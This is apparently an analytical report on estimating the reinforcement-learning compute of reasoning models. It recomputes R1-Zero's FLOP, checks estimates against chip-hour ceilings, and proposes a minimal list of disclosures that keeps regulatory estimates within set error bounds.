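| Mean response length | 4,000 | about 6,000 | × 1.5 |
| FLOP per parameter per token | 8 | about 16 | × 2 |
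| All together | 6.2 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 | ÷ 33 |

Errors in the two batch figures raised the estimate by a factor of 128. The other three assumptions were all too low and together lowered it by a factor of 3.9. With the right batch figures and everything else unchanged, the estimate would have been 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about a quarter of the recomputed total.

Erdil may have misread DeepSeekMath's batch size of 1,024 as a number of questions. DeepSeek writes in the later paper that 32 questions per step result in "a training batch size of 512", so the batch size there counts rollouts. If the 1,024 also counted rollouts, each DeepSeekMath step had 16 questions with 64 samples each, and Erdil multiplied by 64 one time too many. Without the extra factor, the same assumptions give 9.7 × 10^21 FLOP, half the recomputed total. Erdil's alternative guess of 512 matches the published batch size, but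 the published figure counts rollouts, not questions.

The estimate influenced later work. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of how far reasoning training can scale used 6 × 10^23 FLOP as a baseline for OpenAI's o1, and named R1 as one of two models with more than 10^23 FLOP of reasoning training. The recomputed figure for R1-Zero is well below that. The analysis also considered a scenario in which the frontier was near R1 and reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months. If the starting point were 33 times lower, RL would catch up with total training compute five to eight months later.

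### Does the recipe agree with itself?

An outsider can partly check a declared recipe by testing whether its numbers are consistent. In DeepSeek's recipe, the word "step" could be misread. The system generated 8,192 responses per round, split them randomly into 16 batches, and made one update per batch. If a step meant one round rather than one update, the run would have produced 85 million responses and taken about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 16 times the recomputed total and half the original estimate.

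Three other statements in *DeepSeek-R1* rule this out. A figure caption defines a training step as one policy update. The stated batch of 512 is exactly a sixteenth of 8,192. And DeepSeek says that the run lasted 1.6 epochs, meaning passes over the questions, whereas 10,400 full rounds would have drawn 5.3 million questions, or dozens of passes over any data set of the size it describes. (DeepSeek also calls a whole round "each rollout", which could mislead a reader who takes a rollout to be a single response.)

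The figure of 1.6 epochs doesn't fit the size of the data set, however. The run drew 32 questions in each of 10,400 steps, or 332,800 in total, so 1.6 epochs would require a set of 208,000 questions. The supplement lists only 80,000: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The text mentions another 8,000 bug-fixing problems. With 88,000 questions, the run would have lasted 3.8 epochs. Adding the 66,000 general questions, which DeepSeek used only for R1, would still give 2.2.

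The simplest explanation is that the list describes the data for R1, and that R1-Zero trained on a larger set. That would leave the compute estimate unchanged, since it depends on the total number of questions the run drew, including repeats. Alternatively, one of the other figures could be wrong. A run of 1.6 passes over 88,000 questions would draw only 140,800, which would make the estimate 2.4 times too high. The number of steps is probably right, because several of DeepSeek's graphs extend to 10,000 steps or beyond. An error in the number of questions per step is harder to exclude, although the batch size and the round size would have to be wrong as well.

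### A ceiling from the hardware

Chip-hours provide a check that doesn't depend on batch sizes or response lengths. The hardware formula is

compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that goes into the counted operations. Setting it to 100% gives a ceiling that no run can exceed.

R1-Zero trained on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, put the H800's peak at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for 16-bit numbers. The ceiling is therefore

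512 × (198 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The January estimate is 1.7 times this ceiling. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of V3's pre-training, so the estimate isn't strictly impossible. But training would have had to run at about 84% of the 8-bit peak, far above the 23% that Epoch AI calculated for V3's pre-training. Anyone who knew the chip-hours could have rejected the estimate without knowing the batch sizes, but DeepSeek had not yet published the chip-hours.

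A step is also unlikely to have been a full round of generation, because that would put the run at more than 80% of the 16-bit peak.

The recomputed total of 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP implies a utilisation of 5%, with a range of roughly 4 to 11%. For RL, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20% in their main text, but use 1 to 10% as the 10th and 90th percentiles in the simulation described in their appendix. R1-Zero's 5% is at the bottom of the first range and in the middle of the second. Multiplying the ceiling by the first range gives 1.8 to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and multiplying it by the second gives 0.4 to 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Either result would have been much closer to the recomputed total than the January estimate was.

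At 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, RL would have cost as much as pre-training only if utilisation had fallen to about 5%, a possibility Erdil considered and rejected as unrealistic. DeepSeek's utilisation was in fact about 5% when measured against the 16-bit peak. RL was still cheap because the run generated about 65 times fewer tokens than Erdil had assumed.

Erdil's estimate was closer in dollars than in operations. Erdil put the cost of R1-Zero's RL phase at about $1 million, while DeepSeek reports $202,000 at the same price of $2 per chip-hour. The cost estimate was therefore five times too high, compared with 33 times for the operations. Erdil had assumed that RL used the chips as efficiently as pre-training, but each chip averaged about 0.5 × 10^14 operations per second during R1-Zero's training, compared with 3.4 × 10^14 during pre-training. Erdil overestimated both the total operations and the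 work done per chip-hour, and these errors partly cancelled out in the cost estimate.

For R1, Erdil considered doubling the figure to cover another RL phase like the first, but kept $1 million as his estimate for everything after pre-training. DeepSeek reports 41,000 chip-hours for R1 and 5,000 for creating its fine-tuning data, bringing the total to 147,000 hours, or $294,000.

Waiting for long responses probably explains much of the low utilisation. The 10,400 steps took 650 rounds of generation, averaging about 18 minutes per round. Each round had 8,192 responses and could not finish until the longest was done. If one response in each round reached the length limit, at the 50 tokens per second that Erdil took from DeepSeek's public service, it would have taken 11 minutes under the first limit and 22 under the second. Over the whole run, these longest responses would have taken 143 of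 the 198 hours, and most of the chips would have been mostly idle near the end of each round.

### Llama-Nemotron Ultra

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports about 140,000 H100-hours of RL on 576 chips, or ten days, for Nvidia's reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a dense model with 253 billion parameters. Each round had 72 prompts with 16 samples each, for 1,152 rollouts. The trainer made two updates of 576 rollouts per round, so the policy trained on each rollout once. The report doesn't state the number of rounds or the mean rollout length, so an outsider can't calculate the total compute from the recipe alone.

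Epoch AI used the hardware formula instead. With a 16-bit peak of 10^15 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the hours convert to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI took the 30% from large-scale training in general and warned that RL could differ. At a utilisation of 5 to 20%, the total would be between 2.5 × 10^22 and 1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Nvidia's generation speed gives a tighter limit. The chips generated at most "32 tokens/s/GPU/prompt", which most plausibly means 32 tokens per second for either each chip or each rollout. There were twice as many rollouts in a round as chips, so the second reading allows twice as many tokens. Generating at this speed for all ten days, without stopping to train, would have produced 16 billion tokens on the first reading and 32 billion on the second.

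With a GRPO coefficient of 12, the highest for one epoch, these limits correspond to 4.9 × 10^22 and 9.8 × 10^22 FLOP before attention. Utilisation was therefore at most about 10 or 20%, and probably much lower, since the chips also spent time training and seldom generated at top speed. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 × 10^23 was too high by a factor of at least 1.5, and more likely 3 or more. The limits don't include the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that compared answers with the correct ones. Even if it had read every response in full, it would have added about 5% to the policy's operations.

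The same report mentions "> 90% utilization of the GPUs", which most likely describes how full the GPUs' memory was, not how fast they calculated, because the phrase comes from a passage about fitting the model into memory. Treating it as compute utilization in the hardware formula would give 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

### The largest ScaleRL run

Khatri and colleagues call their RL method ScaleRL. Their largest run with an 8-billion-parameter model took 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, almost the same number as R1-Zero. Its batch size of 2,048 could mean prompts or rollouts. Their appendix supports rollouts, the smaller reading, because it compares runs with batch sizes of 512, 768 and 2,048, and the 768 is certainly a number of rollouts.

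On that reading, the run's 7,400 steps produced 15 million rollouts. The mean length isn't stated, but the limit of 14,336 tokens gives an upper bound. With ScaleRL's coefficient of 8, it is

8 × (8 × 10^9) × (15.2 × 10^6) × 14,336 ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP

A GB200 chip has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, so the hardware could have performed at most 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation was therefore at most 1.5%, not counting attention compute. If the batch had been 2,048 prompts, the upper bound would be 25%, and actual utilisation might be about half that, since few responses reach the length limit.

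An outsider who assumed the usual utilisation of 5 to 20% would therefore choose the larger batch and probably overestimate the compute by a factor of 16. The standard ScaleRL run shows why that assumption is unsafe here. Its batch size is known to be 768 rollouts, and 1,000 steps took about 1,500 chip-hours. Even if every response had reached the length limit, utilisation would have been about 5%, so the actual utilisation was lower.

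How these runs divided their chips helps explain this. In runs with 80 chips, 64 only generated rollouts and the other 16 only trained the model. At a coefficient of 8, generation takes a quarter of the operations, so those 64 chips performed only a quarter of the total.

### A 2026 run with both figures

*RSIMed* (2026) describes medical models trained with RL and reports both operations and chip-hours, so there is no need to guess a batch size or mean length. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, used 2.75 × 10^20 FLOP and trained on four Nvidia B200 chips for 222 hours (887 chip-hours). The FLOP and chip-hour totals both exclude validation. At a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, utilisation was 3.8%.

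A judge and a proposer, the model that writes practice questions, ran on a separate server that the chip-hours exclude. If the FLOP total includes these models, as the accounting suggests, the four training chips did slightly less than 3.8%. The server kept no token logs for the two models, so their part of the count uses assumed averages of 1,600 tokens per rollout for the judge and 10,000 per accepted question for the proposer.

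The smaller model, which has 9 billion parameters, used 1.45 × 10^20 FLOP in 476 chip-hours. Both models needed about 325 chip-hours per 10^20 FLOP, although one is three times the size of the other. Utilisation may therefore be fairly stable within one company's system even when it differs a lot between systems.

The table puts the runs side by side, with ceilings for 16-bit numbers.

| Run | Chip-hours | Ceiling (FLOP) | Operations (FLOP) | Utilisation |
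|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 (H800) | 3.6 × 10^23 | about 1.9 × 10^22 | about 5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 (H100) | 5.0 × 10^23 | at most 4.9 or 9.8 × 10^22 | at most 10 or 20% |
| ScaleRL, standard, first 1,000 steps | 1,500 (GB200) | 1.4 × 10^22 | at most 7 × 10^20 | at most 5% |
| ScaleRL, largest | 100,000 (GB200) | 9.0 × 10^23 | at most 1.4 × 10^22 | at most 1.5% |
| RSIMed, 27 billion parameters | 887 (B200) | 7.2 × 10^21 | 2.75 × 10^20 | 3.8% |

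The 5 to 20% range in Denain and Wu's main text looks too high for these runs, and the 1 to 10% range in their appendix fits better. With the higher range, the hardware formula gives 3.6 to 14 × 10^20 FLOP for the RSIMed run, entirely above the reported figure. The lower range gives 0.7 to 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which includes the reported figure but is too wide to establish much more than the order of magnitude.

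## Which figures must be declared to keep the error within a given bound?

Two wrong batch figures raised the R1-Zero estimate by a factor of 128, while the other three wrong assumptions together changed it by less than a factor of four. The effect of a missing figure depends on where it enters the calculation, so we can work out which figures a developer must declare for a given accuracy.

### A reference recipe

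Suppose a developer trains a policy with 30 billion active parameters using GRPO. The run has 2,000 steps, 128 prompts per step and 16 samples per prompt. Rollouts average 8,000 tokens, with a cap of 32,768, and the policy trains on each one once. The run is hypothetical, but its size is in the range of R1-Zero's:

2,000 × 128 × 16 × 8,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10^10 tokens

8 × (30 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^10) ≈ 7.9 × 10^21 FLOP

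The table shows what happens when the developer omits one figure or detail at a time and an outsider has to fill it in.

| What the recipe leaves out | What the outsider does | Result (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, but it gives the cap | Uses 32,768 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 4.1 times too high |
| Mean length, but it gives the final length | Uses 14,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.75 times too high |
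| Samples per prompt | Assumes 8 to 64 | 0.4 to 3.1 × 10^22 | Eightfold range |
| Whether there is one extra forward pass | Uses 8N or 10N | 7.9 or 9.8 × 10^21 | 25% between the two |
| That the system discards and replaces a third of all groups | Uses 8N | 7.9 × 10^21 | True total is about 12% higher |

In the second row, the mean length rises steadily from 2,000 tokens at the start of the run to 14,000 at the end, so the average is 8,000. In the last row, the policy generates 1.5 tokens for each one it trains on, which raises the coefficient from 8 to 9.

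If the recipe lists a third of the groups as "filtered" without specifying whether the system replaces them, the total could be either 5.9 × 10^21 or 8.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

### How an error reaches the total

The simple count is the product of six factors: the coefficient, the active parameters, the steps, the prompts per step, the samples per prompt and the mean length. An error in any of them changes the result in the same proportion. For example, if the true number of samples per prompt is twice the assumed number, the true total is twice the estimate.

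The estimator adds judges and attention to this product as separate terms. If a term makes up a share s of the true total and is estimated at f times its true value, the error changes the total by (f − 1) × s. For a judge that performs 10% of a run's operations, an estimate of twice the true value makes the total 10% too high, and an estimate of half the true value makes it 5% too low.

Leaving out a term understates the total by at most that term's share, but guessing its value can overstate the total by any amount. An estimator still has to know that a term's share is small before ignoring it. The closed judge in the earlier example could have added from 4% to 370% to the policy's compute, depending on the judge's size.

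By the same rule, errors in RL estimates used to matter little. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. At that ratio, an estimate of post-training that is three times too high adds only 2% to the estimated total for a model. When post-training is half of the total, the same error doubles the estimated total. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that tripling post-training compute would soon be much like tripling the whole compute budget.

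Parameter work grows in proportion to response length, and attention work grows with its square. Suppose the reference policy is a dense model whose attention work equals its parameter work at a position of 30,000 tokens, roughly as in Qwen3-32B. If every rollout has 8,000 tokens, attention adds 13% to the parameter work. If every rollout has 16,000, the parameter work doubles and the attention work quadruples, so the total rises by a factor of 2.24.

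### How errors combine

Several uncertain factors rarely all err in the same direction. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and independent errors in a sum combine by the square root of the sum of their squares. If the factors are uncertain by f₁, f₂ and so on in either direction, the total is uncertain by F, where

ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …)

Two independent errors of up to a factor of 2 combine to a factor of 2.7, and four combine to a factor of 4, rather than the 4 and 16 that multiplying them would give. This assumes that each error is equally likely to be upward or downward on the logarithmic scale.

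Suppose an outsider knows the reference recipe except for three figures. The number of samples is between 8 and 64, a factor of 2.8 either side of the geometric mean. The mean length is uncertain by a factor of 1.75, and the coefficient is either 8 or 10, a factor of 1.12 measured the same way. The combined uncertainty is a factor of 3.3, or 5.5 if all three errors are in the same direction.

If the developer then discloses the coefficient, the combined factor falls only from 3.27 to 3.26. Disclosing the number of samples lowers it to 1.8. The largest uncertainty dominates the result, so a regulator who can request only one figure should request the most uncertain one.

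Denain and Wu's published conversion of operations into dollars shows the same effect. Their 10th-to-90th-percentile ranges are $1.50 to $3.00 for the price per chip-hour and, in their appendix, 1 to 10% for RL utilisation. The price is uncertain by a factor of 1.4 either way, and utilisation by 3.2. Together they give a factor of 3.3, so knowing the price exactly would hardly improve the cost estimate.

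### Errors with a common cause

Denain and Wu estimate the cost of several models by running 50,000 simulations with random inputs. Each simulation uses one utilisation and one price for every model, because they regard both as conditions of the market or the period. If they drew separate values for each model, high costs for some models would offset low costs for others, and the total would look more certain than it is. For ten RL runs of equal size, separate draws would reduce the uncertainty from utilisation from a factor of 3.2 to roughly 1.6. Separate draws would be justified only if each run's utilisation had its own causes. The two RSIMed runs needed almost the same chip time per operation, which suggests that the causes are shared by runs on one company's system.

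Errors in assumptions about a recipe can also share a cause. Erdil took both batch figures for R1-Zero from the same earlier paper, and may have got both wrong through one misreading. The errors, by factors of 32 and 4, multiplied instead of partly cancelling.

Omissions are a more common problem, because they all point the same way. An estimator who overlooks a pass, a discarded rollout or a judge always gets a total that is too low. To see how quickly this adds up, suppose that the reference run has these further details:

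- The system discards a third of all groups and replaces them.
- The trainer recomputes the old policy's probabilities.
- Attention takes 2.0 million FLOP per pair of tokens, which matches the dense model above, and the mean of the squared lengths is twice the square of the mean.
- A judge with 8 billion active parameters reads every rollout and writes one token for every ten it reads.

| Work | FLOP (10^21) | Added to the simple count |
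|---|---|---|
| Simple count, 8N per token | 7.86 | – |
| Generating the discarded third | 0.98 | 12.5% |
| Recomputing old probabilities | 1.97 | 25% |
| Attention | 2.88 | 37% |
| Judge, without its attention | 0.87 | 11% |
| Total | 14.56 | 85% |

An outsider who knew the original recipe exactly would count only 54% of these operations. Combining the four omissions as if they were independent errors would suggest that this simple count was off by about 47%, but the true total is 85% higher than the count.

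### Levels of declaration

The next table shows how much error different declarations allow for this run. Every row assumes that the recipe includes the number of active parameters, the identity of any judge and the number of times the policy trains on each rollout. The last figure is needed because training for four epochs instead of one could more than triple the total.

If the recipe gives no other details, the total per trained token could plausibly lie between about 9N and 21N. At the low end, there is no filter or extra pass, all rollouts have the same length, and the judge reads almost nothing. At the high end, the system discards and replaces half of all groups and makes two extra passes, the mean squared length is three times the square of the mean length, and the judge reads everything. The reference run is near the middle, at 14.8N.

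| Target | What the developer also declares | What stays uncertain | Error if independent | Error if all one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of ten | Steps, prompts per step, length cap | Samples (8 to 64), mean length (2,048 to 16,384), operations per token (9N to 21N) | Factor of 4.6 | Factor of 12 |
| Factor of two | Total rollouts trained on, mean length to within 25% | Operations per token (9N to 21N) | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 1.9 |
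| 30% | T_gen, T_train, extra passes | Spread of lengths, tokens through the judge | 11% | 13% |
| 10% | Also squared lengths, attention design, judge's tokens, and what each count includes | Rounding and small omissions | A few percent | About 5% |

The ranges are judgments, and a run with an unusual design could fall outside them. The order of the rows is more reliable. An outsider with a count of rollouts and a decent estimate of their mean length can estimate the compute to within a factor of two. Meeting the 30% margin in the European guidelines requires token counts from the logs, because the recipe's settings don't determine how many tokens the policy generates. In *Divergent Paths*, for example, T_gen varied almost threefold between runs with the same numbers of steps, tasks and samples.

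The error in the third row also depends on the model. If attention takes as much compute relative to the policy's parameter count as it does in DeepSeek-V3, not knowing the spread of lengths leaves an error of up to 30% instead of 13%. A developer with such a model can't be sure of meeting the European margin using the mean length alone.

Conventions for counting operations start to matter when the error bound is 10%. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of combining RL with worked solutions from a stronger model, and used the operation counter of a common RL framework. The formula includes the input embedding as well as the output layer, and it treats every token as if it attended to the whole sequence. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in the paper's main experiments, these two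 choices raise the count by about 13% at a length of 4,000 tokens, compared with leaving out the embedding and averaging attention over positions. Two estimators with identical logs could therefore differ by more than 10%.

Speculative decoding could also use up the whole error margin. In the earlier example with four guesses per round, it adds about 12% to an 8N estimate. A developer who wants to meet the tightest target has to say whether T_gen includes the guesses.

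### Comparison with Epoch AI's confidence bands

Epoch AI labels a compute estimate "confident" (a 90% interval of a factor of 3), "likely" (a factor of 10) or "speculative" (a factor of 31), depending on which details are missing. An estimate gets the "confident" label if the developer reports the figures directly, if the calculation needs no assumptions, or if the only unknown is the utilisation of a language model's training run, which Epoch AI usually puts at 30 to 50%.

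An estimate drops to "likely" when further details are ambiguous. For example, MedBERT's developers reported training the medical model for one week on one chip, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's faster matrix units. These missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI's example of a "speculative" estimate is GPT-4, because its training time is estimated from secondhand reports.

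By this standard, the first level in the table is "likely" and the other three are "confident". The bands are useful for comparing models whose compute differs by orders of magnitude, but they can't distinguish a recipe that allows an error of a factor of two from one that allows an error of 10%.

Even with exact chip-hours, an estimate of RL compute based on them alone would be only "likely", not "confident", because utilisation is too uncertain. Denain and Wu's range of 1 to 10% for utilisation covers 80% of their distribution, and a 90% interval from the same distribution would extend to a factor of 4.4 either way. Epoch AI generally prefers to count operations when it has enough information, since hardware estimates need an assumption about utilisation. That preference is even better justified for RL than for pre-training.

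When developers disclose nothing about RL, the range is wider still. In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, Epoch AI assumed that training the o-series reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training their base models, again as the 10th and 90th percentiles. This corresponds to a 90% interval of about a factor of 9 either way. The base model's compute is also uncertain, with Epoch AI putting GPT-4o at 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Combining the two uncertainties gives a factor of 11 for the RL compute of a model built on GPT-4o, which is just inside the "speculative" band.

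This uncertainty barely affects the total for such a model, which is 1.01 to 1.30 times the base model's compute. It would matter far more for a model like GPT-5, for which Epoch AI believes OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller base model. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5, but said the exact numbers are uncertain. It also noted that what counts as training compute is unclear, since a larger model may have generated training data for a smaller one.

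Benchmark scores can sometimes replace missing details, but they don't work for models trained heavily with RL. In its survey of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI fitted curves relating benchmark scores to known training compute, then used them to estimate the compute of models that disclosed too little. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch AI didn't apply the method to o1 because reasoning models also use more compute when answering, which changes how scores relate to training compute. It lists o1 and o3 as probably above 10^25 FLOP but gives no estimate for either.

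### The shortest sufficient list

A developer can get an outsider to within 10% with six items. The values are for the reference run with all its details:

- the policy's active parameters, with a statement of what the number includes: 30 billion, without the input embedding
- T_gen: 49.2 billion tokens
- T_train: 32.8 billion tokens
- the number of extra forward passes per token: one, over the 32.8 billion tokens that reach the trainer
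- the sums of squared lengths, with the attention design: 7.9 × 10^14 for generation and 5.2 × 10^14 for training, at 2.0 million FLOP per pair of tokens
- the active parameters of each judge or other helper model, with the tokens it processes: 8 billion, and 54 billion tokens

Anyone can reproduce the 14.56 × 10^21 FLOP from these figures. A run with a critic needs entries for both the critic's updates and its predictions. If some layers use windows or selection limits, a histogram of lengths has to replace the sums of squares.

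In general, none of the six figures can be left out. T_gen and T_train are poor substitutes for each other, because filters, replay and lost caches make the two token counts differ. Omitting the extra pass would lower this run's total, excluding attention, by 14%. Attention makes up 20% of the full total and the judge 6%, and both could be much larger in another run.

The two token counts also remove ambiguities that a description of the algorithm leaves open. For runs that filter groups and refill the batch, Ding and colleagues give the operations per step as

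(K × B_gen + 3 × B_train) × G × S × forward operations per token

Here B_gen is the number of prompts per round of generation, B_train the number of prompts in the training batch, G the number of samples per prompt, S the sequence length and K the number of rounds needed to fill the batch. In one of their set-ups, each round generates 8 responses to each of 16 prompts, or 128 in total. If the batch size of 64 counts prompts, four rounds fill the batch when every group passes the filter, and the policy uses 8N per trained token. If only half the groups pass, filling the batch takes eight rounds, and the policy uses 10N per trained token. K is a result of the run, so it cannot be read from the recipe's settings. Ding and colleagues calculated the compute of their RL runs from prompt and response lengths that the software had logged.

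Their estimate for LUFFY, which adds a ready-made solution to each group, shows why the two token counts should stay separate. Their formula includes generation compute for the ready-made solutions, although the policy didn't write them. With the lengths that Limozin and colleagues reported for LUFFY, this makes the total 6% higher than counting generation compute only for what the policy wrote. A reader with both token counts could calculate the total either way.

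Token counts and model sizes let a regulator, a database and a rival researcher each apply their own rules to the same run, which the FLOP breakdown that Wilhelm recommends does not allow. They are also easy to collect, since Wilhelm logged the actual token counts for every run in a university study.

### What steps and batch sizes are still good for

The list omits steps, prompts per step, samples per prompt and the cap. Once a developer declares the token counts, the total can be calculated without these settings, but they make mistakes easier to find.

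In the reference run, steps × prompts × samples gives 4.1 million rollouts. Dividing T_train by that number gives 8,000 tokens per rollout, which is below the cap and can be compared with any published graph of response length. A reader who mistook each step for a full round of 16 updates, as one could with R1-Zero, would get 66 million rollouts of 500 tokens each, which is obviously too short for a model that reasons at length.

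The squared lengths have to fit as well. For a given number of rollouts and tokens, their sum is smallest when all rollouts have the same length, and it can't exceed the cap multiplied by the number of tokens. Ignoring prompts, the limits for the reference run are

(3.28 × 10^10)² ÷ (4.1 × 10^6) ≈ 2.6 × 10^14

32,768 × (3.28 × 10^10) ≈ 1.1 × 10^15

The declared value of 5.2 × 10^14 lies between them. If the developer had reported the true squared lengths but a T_train below 16 billion tokens, the figures would have implied that the average token was in a rollout longer than the cap, which is impossible.

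The ratio of T_gen to T_train is another check. Here it is 1.5, which is consistent with a system that discards a third of all groups and replaces them. A ratio of 5 would need another explanation, such as abandoned rollouts or an agent that rereads its history.

### Forecasts made before training

One objection is that a developer can't declare token counts for a run that hasn't happened, which is why Cheng, Xie and colleagues budget in rollouts. But some laws apply to developers who only plan to exceed a threshold, so those developers need an estimate before the run begins.

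The objection is right about the first forecast, but the error shrinks as the run proceeds. In the reference run, suppose the developer always assumes that the current mean length will last until the end:

| Share of steps completed | Mean length so far | Current mean length | Forecast for the whole run | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 2,000 | 2,000 | 75% too low |
| 25% | 3,500 | 5,000 | 4,625 | 42% too low |
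| 50% | 5,000 | 8,000 | 6,500 | 19% too low |
| 75% | 6,500 | 11,000 | 7,625 | 5% too low |

Even this crude method comes within 30% by the halfway point. Extending the trend would be more accurate while growth stays steady, but it could fail when the developer raises the cap or changes the mix of problems.

A developer can also limit the unknown quantity by declaring a token budget. Suppose the developer of the reference run had promised to stop, or to file a new declaration, once the policy had generated 60 billion tokens. Even if the policy trained on all of them and every rollout reached the length cap, the run would take at most 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP, including attention and the judge, which is twice what it actually used. Without the budget, the planned number of rollouts and the length cap give a ceiling of 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, even if the developer correctly predicts the share of discarded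 groups.

If responses grow faster than expected, the budget may force the developer to interrupt the run to file a new declaration. A regulator could reduce this burden by requiring one only when the forecast approaches a legal threshold.

### Declarations that may be false

The other objection is that a developer could lie. A longer list doesn't prevent this, but it makes careless lies harder. A bare total can't be checked against other declared figures, whereas someone who lowers T_train in the full list also has to adjust the squared lengths, the judge's tokens, the number of rollouts and any graph of response length.

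A dishonest developer can understate the compute and still pass every internal check by leaving out part of the run. Suppose the developer reports only the first 1,400 of the 2,000 steps. Because responses are longest at the end, this hides 46% of the trained tokens. The graph of response length would stop at 10,400 tokens instead of 14,000, and an outsider without access to the final model would have no reason to find that strange.

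Chip-hours don't easily expose this lie either. They put an upper limit on the compute, which is how an outsider could have rejected the R1-Zero estimate, but this catches only totals that are too high. At a utilisation of 5% on Nvidia's H100 chips, the reference run takes about 81,000 chip-hours. If the developer declared half of the operations and reported the chip-hours truthfully, utilisation would appear to be 2.5%, well within the range for RL. Detecting the missing half would require evidence from inside the run, such as stored rollouts, copies of the model's weights from different steps, or logs that the developer couldn't rewrite afterwards. An inspector can use the six items to work out which of those records to ask for.
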